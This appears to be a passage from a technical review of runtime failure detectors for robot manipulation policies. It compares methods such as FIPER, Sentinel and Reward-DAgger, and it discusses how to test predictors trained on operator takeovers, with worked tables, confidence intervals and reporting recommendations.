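FAIL-Detect (2025), by Xu and colleagues, flags observations that would be unlikely in a successful run. It trains a network to turn familiar observations into random noise centered on zero. The network maps an unfamiliar observation far from zero, and that distance is the score, called logpZO. Because the score depends only on what the robot observes, it can miss a failure that looks ordinary.

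In SAFE's tests of logpZO on several tasks at once, the average AUROC fell from 0.80 on seen tasks to 0.71 on unseen ones. SAFE's version of logpZO also learned from failed runs, so these results don't show how the original would have done.

FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, predicts failure only when two warning signs appear together. The first is a series of unfamiliar observations. To detect these, FIPER uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more when an observation is unfamiliar. The second sign is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples many action sequences for the same observation and measures how scattered they are. It uses entropy instead of variance so that a clear choice between passing an obstacle on the left or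 the right doesn't count as uncertainty.

On five tasks, with object sizes and positions changed to provoke failures, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one. Requiring both an unfamiliar scene and an uncertain policy helps FIPER avoid false alarms in unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle, but FIPER misses a failure if the scene looks familiar or the policy is confidently wrong.

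*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) showed that unfamiliarity alone is a poor predictor of failure. Two simulated robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and the policy succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared images with those from earlier successes raised an alarm on all of these successful runs.

Sentinel uses separate detectors for two kinds of failure. The first detects erratic behavior by comparing successive plans. A policy that plans several actions ahead makes overlapping plans, and if the overlapping parts keep disagreeing, the robot is probably switching between courses of action. The second detects when a robot steadily does the wrong thing. It gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model classifies the robot as failing or not.

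Each detector misses some of what the other catches. In tests where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, comparing plans caught 44% of failures. The vision-language model caught only 77% of erratic failures, which are harder to see. Together they caught 93% of the no-progress failures but raised false alarms by 7%. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer at the time, so a confident mistake that does its damage quickly would be over before the alarm. Both detectors could miss a steady mistake with little visible effect.

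### Reward-DAgger: watching progress

The gate in Li and colleagues' Reward-DAgger also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. It uses Robometer-4B, a model trained on many robot tasks, to estimate progress from 0 to 1 based on video and a written instruction. The gate calls a person if estimated progress drops or stops rising.

To judge the trend, it uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if progress rises throughout a window of time, −1 if it falls throughout, and near 0 if there is no clear trend. With the settings Li and colleagues chose, the alarm goes off if

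- ρ < −0.9 over the last 75 steps and progress has fallen by at least 0.05 from its peak in that window, or
- ρ < 0 over the last 225 steps.

For example, the first condition detects a dropped object, and the second detects a robot that keeps missing its grasp. The fall must be at least 0.05 because ρ measures only direction, so a tiny but steady fall could otherwise set off the alarm.

In simulation, the two windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds. Suppose the insertion arm used the same durations, and its estimated progress rose until the part jammed at 19.0 seconds, then stayed level apart from noise. The long window would contain some of the earlier rise until 30.25 seconds, which would keep ρ above zero for most of that time. The alarm could then come up to ten seconds after the operator takes over at 20.0 seconds. It would come sooner if the tipping part made estimated progress fall steadily.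 Li and colleagues acknowledge that a stall may last several seconds before the alarm and that their gate reacts to failures instead of anticipating them, which they consider a limitation where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

### How well does the progress gate work?

For each of four simulated tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 200 runs of the robot's policy and tested the gate on 150 of them. At its most accurate settings, the gate's balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any other method's. In runs that could last 40 seconds, the gate took an average of 12 to 18 seconds to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.95 and 7 to 9 seconds to reach 0.80. These times count from the start of the run because nobody marked when each failure began, so they don't show how long before or after that point the gate raised an alarm. FAIL-Detect's score was still competitive at some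 settings that favored early alarms.

The comparison is weak evidence about predictors that learn from people. SAFE and FAIL-Detect's score each had the remaining 50 runs to learn from. In its own LIBERO tests, SAFE trained on about 210 runs, though these covered seven tasks. SAFE was also designed for large vision-language-action policies, but here it was applied to a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations of these tasks. ThriftyDAgger had more data, but its risk estimator came from the end of three rounds of training. None of the methods isolated the effect of takeover labels, so a good classifier trained on takeovers might still have been as accurate and faster.

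Li and colleagues also tested whether the gate's settings transfer between tasks. Settings tuned on one task were unreliable on others, where balanced accuracy fell by 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points on average, depending on how they chose the settings. Settings tuned on three tasks usually did not reduce accuracy on the fourth, though the gate raised the alarm about 7% later. However, one set of three tasks produced settings that lowered accuracy by 11 points on another task. When they tuned on four tasks, accuracy on two new tasks changed by −1.3 and +0.4 points.

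They then used the settings from those four tasks on a real arm without further tuning. A person took over after each alarm in the training runs, and the policy learned from the corrections over two rounds. Diff-DAgger, one of the alternatives, calls for help when the policy is uncertain about its action.

| Real task | Success at the start | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
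| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger was ahead on two tasks, tied on one and behind on one. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so a difference of 5 percentage points is a single run. It also had the highest return on human effort in 9 of 12 comparisons. But for that measure, an alarm counted as a success if a person judged that the robot could still have recovered, and no one actually performed the rescue.

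The gate depends on an accurate estimate of progress on the task. Robometer, the progress model, had been trained on the first three real tasks or similar ones. It had not been trained on emptying the basket, but the policy still improved on that task. When Li and colleagues used a different progress model with the same settings on two real tasks, the policies improved less. Stacking reached 70% instead of 80%, and the marker task reached 25% instead of 40%.

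### Is a second monitor worth its false alarms?

A predictor trained on takeovers can warn early of failures that people have corrected before, and a label-free monitor might catch some of the others. Which monitor to add depends on the failures one expects, such as the blocked part or a part that the arm inserts upside down without any trouble. The likely results below are inferred from how each monitor works, not from tests.

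| Monitor | Part blocked by a chip | Part inserted upside down |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Probably no alarm, because every insertion passes through the halfway position | An alarm only if the camera shows something unusual |
| FIPER | Probably no alarm, because the arm keeps pushing confidently | No alarm if the policy is confident |
| Sentinel | A late alarm from the vision-language model | An alarm only if the model notices the orientation |
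| Reward-DAgger | A late alarm when progress stalls | No alarm if estimated progress keeps rising |

A progress monitor therefore seems the better choice for the arm when a stall does little damage. If the arm can break a part in a second, neither progress monitor would be fast enough.

Two monitors also produce more false alarms than one. If each raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs, and either can call the operator, the combined rate ranges from 5%, if both are always wrong about the same runs, to 10%, if their false alarms never overlap.

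In FIPER's tests with one type of threshold, raising an alarm when either sign appeared, instead of requiring both, increased the share of failures caught from 59% to 93%, but it also increased false alarms from 13% to 57% of successful runs. Sentinel's combination added far fewer false alarms because each of its detectors rarely gives them alone. Agia and colleagues still warn that combining alarms can make false alarms more common in the worst case.

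Whether the extra alarms are worthwhile also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the predictor trained on takeovers misses four in ten failures because they are new kinds. If the second monitor catches half of those, it adds two detected failures for every ten that occur.

| Runs that need a takeover, per 1,000 | Extra failures caught | Extra false alarms, at most | Share of extra alarms that are correct |
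|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 47.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 2 | 49.5 | 4% |

At the earlier 5% threshold, which assumes a broken part costs 20 times as much as a takeover, the second monitor is clearly worth adding in the first row and falls just short in the second. If the operator can instead dismiss a false alarm by glancing at a camera, at a fifth of the cost of a takeover, the threshold drops to 1% and the monitor is worth adding in both rows.

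Making both monitors less sensitive would also limit false alarms. If each threshold is set for a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate cannot exceed 5%, but the takeover-trained predictor will miss more of the kinds of failure it was trained on. Requiring both monitors to agree, as FIPER does with its two signs, would miss the new kinds of failure that the other monitor is meant to catch. The takeover-trained predictor gives the blocked part a score of 0.2%, so the other monitor's alarm would be suppressed.

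Liu and colleagues use both kinds of monitor together in their 2023 system and in Sirius-Fleet, but the combined success of robot and operator doesn't show how much the novelty detector helped with new kinds of failure. Running the held-out experiment with each monitor alone and then with both, at the same total false-alarm rate, would measure how much it helped.

Even a late alarm has some value the first time a new failure occurs, because the operator takes over and that adds an example of the failure to the log. After a few takeovers for blocked parts, the classifier can learn to recognize a blocked part, perhaps early enough to stop the arm before it pushes hard.

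## How can a predictor be tested when the test labels are also takeovers?

Even in the test with 20 held-out takeovers for tipped parts, alarms would be judged against the operator's decisions. If the operator habitually takes over when the arm hesitates above the hole, and a predictor learns to raise an alarm at that point, the alarm will be counted as correct. Splitting the log into training and test runs doesn't help, because the operator has the same habit in both.

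Suppose such a predictor runs on the earlier 1,000 insertions, in which the operator took over 60 times:

| | Runs | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, would have failed | 40 | 36 |
| Takeover, would have succeeded | 20 | 18 |
| No takeover, failed | 10 | 3 |
| No takeover, succeeded | 930 | 30 |

Measured against takeovers, recall is 90% (54/60) and precision is 62% (54/87). Measured against counterfactual failures, recall is 78% (39/50) and precision is 45% (39/87). In the takeover test, 18 alarms count as correct although they were for harmless hesitation, and 3 count as false although they were for failures that the operator overlooked.

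A high score against takeovers still supports the practical claim that fewer people need to watch. An operator who came only when the alarm called would check 87 runs instead of watching 1,000, and would still be there for 54 of the 60 takeovers if the alarms came in time. The score doesn't show that the alarm prevents failures. An operator who relied on it could rescue at most 39 failing runs, one fewer than by watching every run.

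Sa and colleagues acknowledge this limit for ValueFormer, and it also applies to the overlap and distance scores in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Testing on another operator's takeovers would show whether a predictor has only learned one person's habits. It wouldn't reveal mistakes both operators make, such as missing a problem hidden from their camera view.

### Three ways to get independent labels

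The most direct test is to let the robot run without takeovers where failure is harmless, such as in simulation or with cheap parts, and record whether it fails. However, the length of a run can reveal its outcome. In one simulator used in *SAFE*, successful runs stop early while failed ones continue to the time limit, so elapsed time alone could separate them perfectly. *SAFE* therefore cuts all runs of a task to the length of its shortest run before computing AUROC.

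An alarm based only on elapsed time is also a useful baseline. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, such an alarm went off once an attempt had run longer than 95% of the successful ones. It came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for the monitor's alarms.

Annotators can also mark failures in recordings without seeing the takeover flag. They may still recognize a takeover, because the arm often moves differently once a person has control. Engineers could end each clip just before the takeover and mix in clips of ordinary work that end at random points. The annotators would then have to judge what was about to happen, and they may share the operator's opinions.

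The annotators for *SAFE* labeled recordings in which nobody had intervened, so their labels did not depend on actual takeovers. In ambiguous cases, they had to pick the moment when they would have taken over, so the labels still reflected when a person would want to step in. If the robot froze, they usually marked the failure a few seconds later, which makes alarms look earlier. They also marked only failed runs, although successful ones can show signs of trouble too.

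The third option is to run the alarm silently during supervised work, because an audible alarm could prompt the operator to take over, and that takeover would then count as confirming the alarm. The 940 runs without a takeover have known outcomes, so they provide independent labels with no extra work. In the example, the predictor caught 90% of the takeovers but only 3 of the 10 failures that the operator overlooked. That gap would show that the predictor tends to miss the same kinds of failures as the operator.

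| Test | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided runs | Failed runs, damaged parts and time to reset the scene | Covers only harmless failures, and simulated ones may differ from real ones |
| Annotation without the flag | Time from at least two annotators | Annotators may share the operator's opinions |
| Silent alarm | A person has to watch every run | The known failures are only those that the operator overlooked |

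For a robot already at work, the last two tests complement each other. The silent alarm covers the runs without a takeover, so annotators can concentrate on the 60 runs that had one. Replaying those runs in simulation, as Waymo did for its cars, is another option if the simulator is accurate enough.

### How FailPoint-X marks failures

FailPoint-X is a detailed example of independent marking, although Li and colleagues built it to measure how well policies learn from takeovers. After training on takeovers, their policy recovered from failures in 51.9% of attempts on the three easier difficulty levels, compared with 22.5% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But its success rate from normal starting positions, across all levels, fell from 43.9% to 14.0%.

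To collect failures, they let one policy attempt simulated tasks without help. A run counted as a failure if it took more than 1.5 times the average length of a demonstration. For each run, an annotator recorded:

- a judgment of "failure," "no failure" or "uncertain"
- for a failure, the earliest frame at which it might have begun and the frame by which it had certainly happened
- one of eight types: wrong placement, wrong object, collision, missed grasp, dropped object, stuck, drawer not closed, or other
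- whether the failure had no single moment, as when the robot circles in place

The annotator could mark a run "uncertain" instead of guessing. A coordinator withheld 55 annotated runs from the dataset, including 19 that the annotator had marked uncertain and 26 that showed no clear failure.

Marking an interval also gives a fairer measure of how early or late an alarm was. Suppose the annotator decides that the part on the insertion arm began to tip between frames 176 and 184, in a video recorded at 10 frames per second. An alarm at frame 170 is then 0.6 to 1.4 seconds early, while one at frame 180 could be slightly early or late.

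Li and colleagues collected no takeovers for intervals longer than 2 seconds, because such slow failures have no clear starting point. A predictor test should include them, since they can leave the most time for a warning. Li and colleagues did keep 13 test intervals outside their usual length limits. Leaving out these and some other doubtful cases didn't change their main conclusions.

Marked failures in the benchmark also aren't always final. Of the 629, 20 reached the goal later in the same run. When Li and colleagues restarted the original policy from the middle of each test interval, it completed the task in 22.2% of attempts on the three easier levels. The restart cleared the policy's planned actions and gave it up to 1,200 more steps, so the original runs might not have recovered as often. Still, restarting a marked failure several times would allow a predictor to be tested against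 an estimated probability of failure instead of a yes-or-no label.

Testing a predictor on FailPoint-X would require adding successful runs to measure false alarms. It would also require runs at the natural failure rate to measure precision, since the benchmark aims for a fixed number of failures for each task and difficulty level. A second annotator would have to label the runs too, to show how often two people agree.

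### How much can 20 failures show?

If a predictor catches 18 of the 20 tipped parts, its measured recall is 90%, but 20 failures are too few to pin down the true rate. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where p is the measured share, n is the number of failures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 of 20, the interval is about 70 to 97%. For 14 of 20 it is 48 to 85%, so a test this small can't reliably tell the two results apart. Narrowing the interval to about 5 percentage points on either side of 90% takes around 140 failures. A robot that fails in 1% of its runs would need about 14,000 runs to produce them.

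Many real-robot tests have even fewer failures. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the best monitor for placing a pot and its lid on a stove caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. The Wilson intervals are 43 to 90% for recall and 2 to 47% for the false alarm rate. Its AUROC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The researchers had fixed the design in advance, but it was also the best of several designs on these runs, and picking the best after the test tends to exaggerate its performance.

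Counting frames instead of runs makes a test look much more precise than it is. Suppose each of the 20 failures has 20 failing frames, and the predictor flags every frame in 18 runs and none in the other two. It has then flagged 360 of 400 frames, and treating them as independent gives an interval of 87 to 93%. But neighboring frames show almost the same scene, so 19 more frames from the same run add little information. The interval should still be 70 to 97%, because the test has only 20 failures.

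Similar frames also matter when splitting the data. If frame 195 of a run is in the training set and frame 196 is in the test set, the predictor can do well by memorizing that run. Each run should therefore go entirely into one set, as in ValueFormer and *SAFE*. To calculate an interval for a measure like AUROC, researchers can repeatedly draw whole runs at random, with replacement, and recompute the measure each time.

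Claims about new tasks or operators require sampling larger units. Li and colleagues sampled whole groups of related tasks. With only ten groups, their 29.4-point improvement in recovery had a wide interval, from 16.9 to 44.7 points, even though it came from 240 failures with three attempts each.

### Lead time depends on the reference event

In the first insertion run, the part tips at 18.0 seconds and the operator takes over at 20.0. An alarm at 19.0 seconds comes one second before the takeover but one second after the error. If the part would have broken at 23.0 seconds, the alarm comes four seconds before the failure. If a slower operator took over at 22.0 seconds, the same alarm would come three seconds before the takeover without being any better.

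The stove monitor's alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator typically stopped it about two seconds after the attempt went wrong, so a typical alarm probably came around the time the failure began. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explicitly describes Sentinel as detecting failures as they occur, not predicting them.

Very early alarms need a separate check. With one policy, the *SAFE* detector flagged 40% of failures after just one time step, which the researchers present as forecasting. But the robot has barely moved by then, so the detector may have recognized a difficult task or starting position. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports that few of its monitor's alarms came before the failure began, and takes this as a sign that the monitor reacts to the failure and not to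 earlier differences between runs. Comparing failed and successful runs with similar starting positions would show whether early alarms give real warning.

Average lead time can also hide missed failures, because a failure without an alarm has no lead time. *SAFE* avoids this by treating a missed failure as if its alarm had come at the end of the run.

### Separating the alarm from the rescue

The combined success rate of robot and operator doesn't show whether the predictor or the operator needs to improve. Suppose 50 runs would fail without help. If the alarm catches 95% of them in time and the operator rescues 60% of those, 28.5 runs are saved on average. The result is the same if the alarm catches 60% and the operator rescues 95%. A better operator or recovery method would help most in the first case, and a better predictor would help most in the second.

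*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) treats early warning, intervention and recovery after a failure as separate kinds of evidence. To compare how much two predictors help a team, researchers can keep the same policy and operators and randomly choose which predictor raises the alarms in each run.

### What researchers should report

In their survey, Wan and colleagues argue that an agreement rate leaves out three things: whether the model or the human label was wrong when they disagreed, how uncertain the rate is, and what kind of runs it came from. They propose nine measures for models that judge robot behavior. Six apply when a score is used to choose among runs or policies:

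- the number of independent runs
- each type of error separately
- the type of run
- agreement with human labels, and between two annotators
- whether the scores match actual success rates
- the change in error on a different robot

The other three tests are for scores that a policy trains against or that decide whether a robot may act. They measure how much of a training gain other judges confirm, whether the model's errors increase as the policy trains, and how many bad runs a deliberate search can get the model to accept. According to Wan and colleagues, nobody in robotics has yet run such a search against a learned model of this kind. Measuring the change in error during training is especially relevant for a predictor trained on takeovers, because the policy changes with every deployment round.

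Their models approve good behavior instead of flagging bad behavior, so a false positive in their terms is a missed failure for a failure predictor, not a false alarm.

Combining their proposals with the problems above, a test of a failure predictor should report:

- who or what supplied the test labels, and whether the same operator's takeovers were also used for training
- the number of runs, failures and operators, with intervals based on whole runs
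- missed failures and false alarms separately, at a threshold chosen before the test, along with the failure rate
- results from unaided runs, or from at least two annotators and how often they agreed
- lead time before a named event, and how many failures had no alarm
- the results of a simple clock on the same runs
- the share of timely alarms that led to a rescue
- results for both the first policy and the latest one
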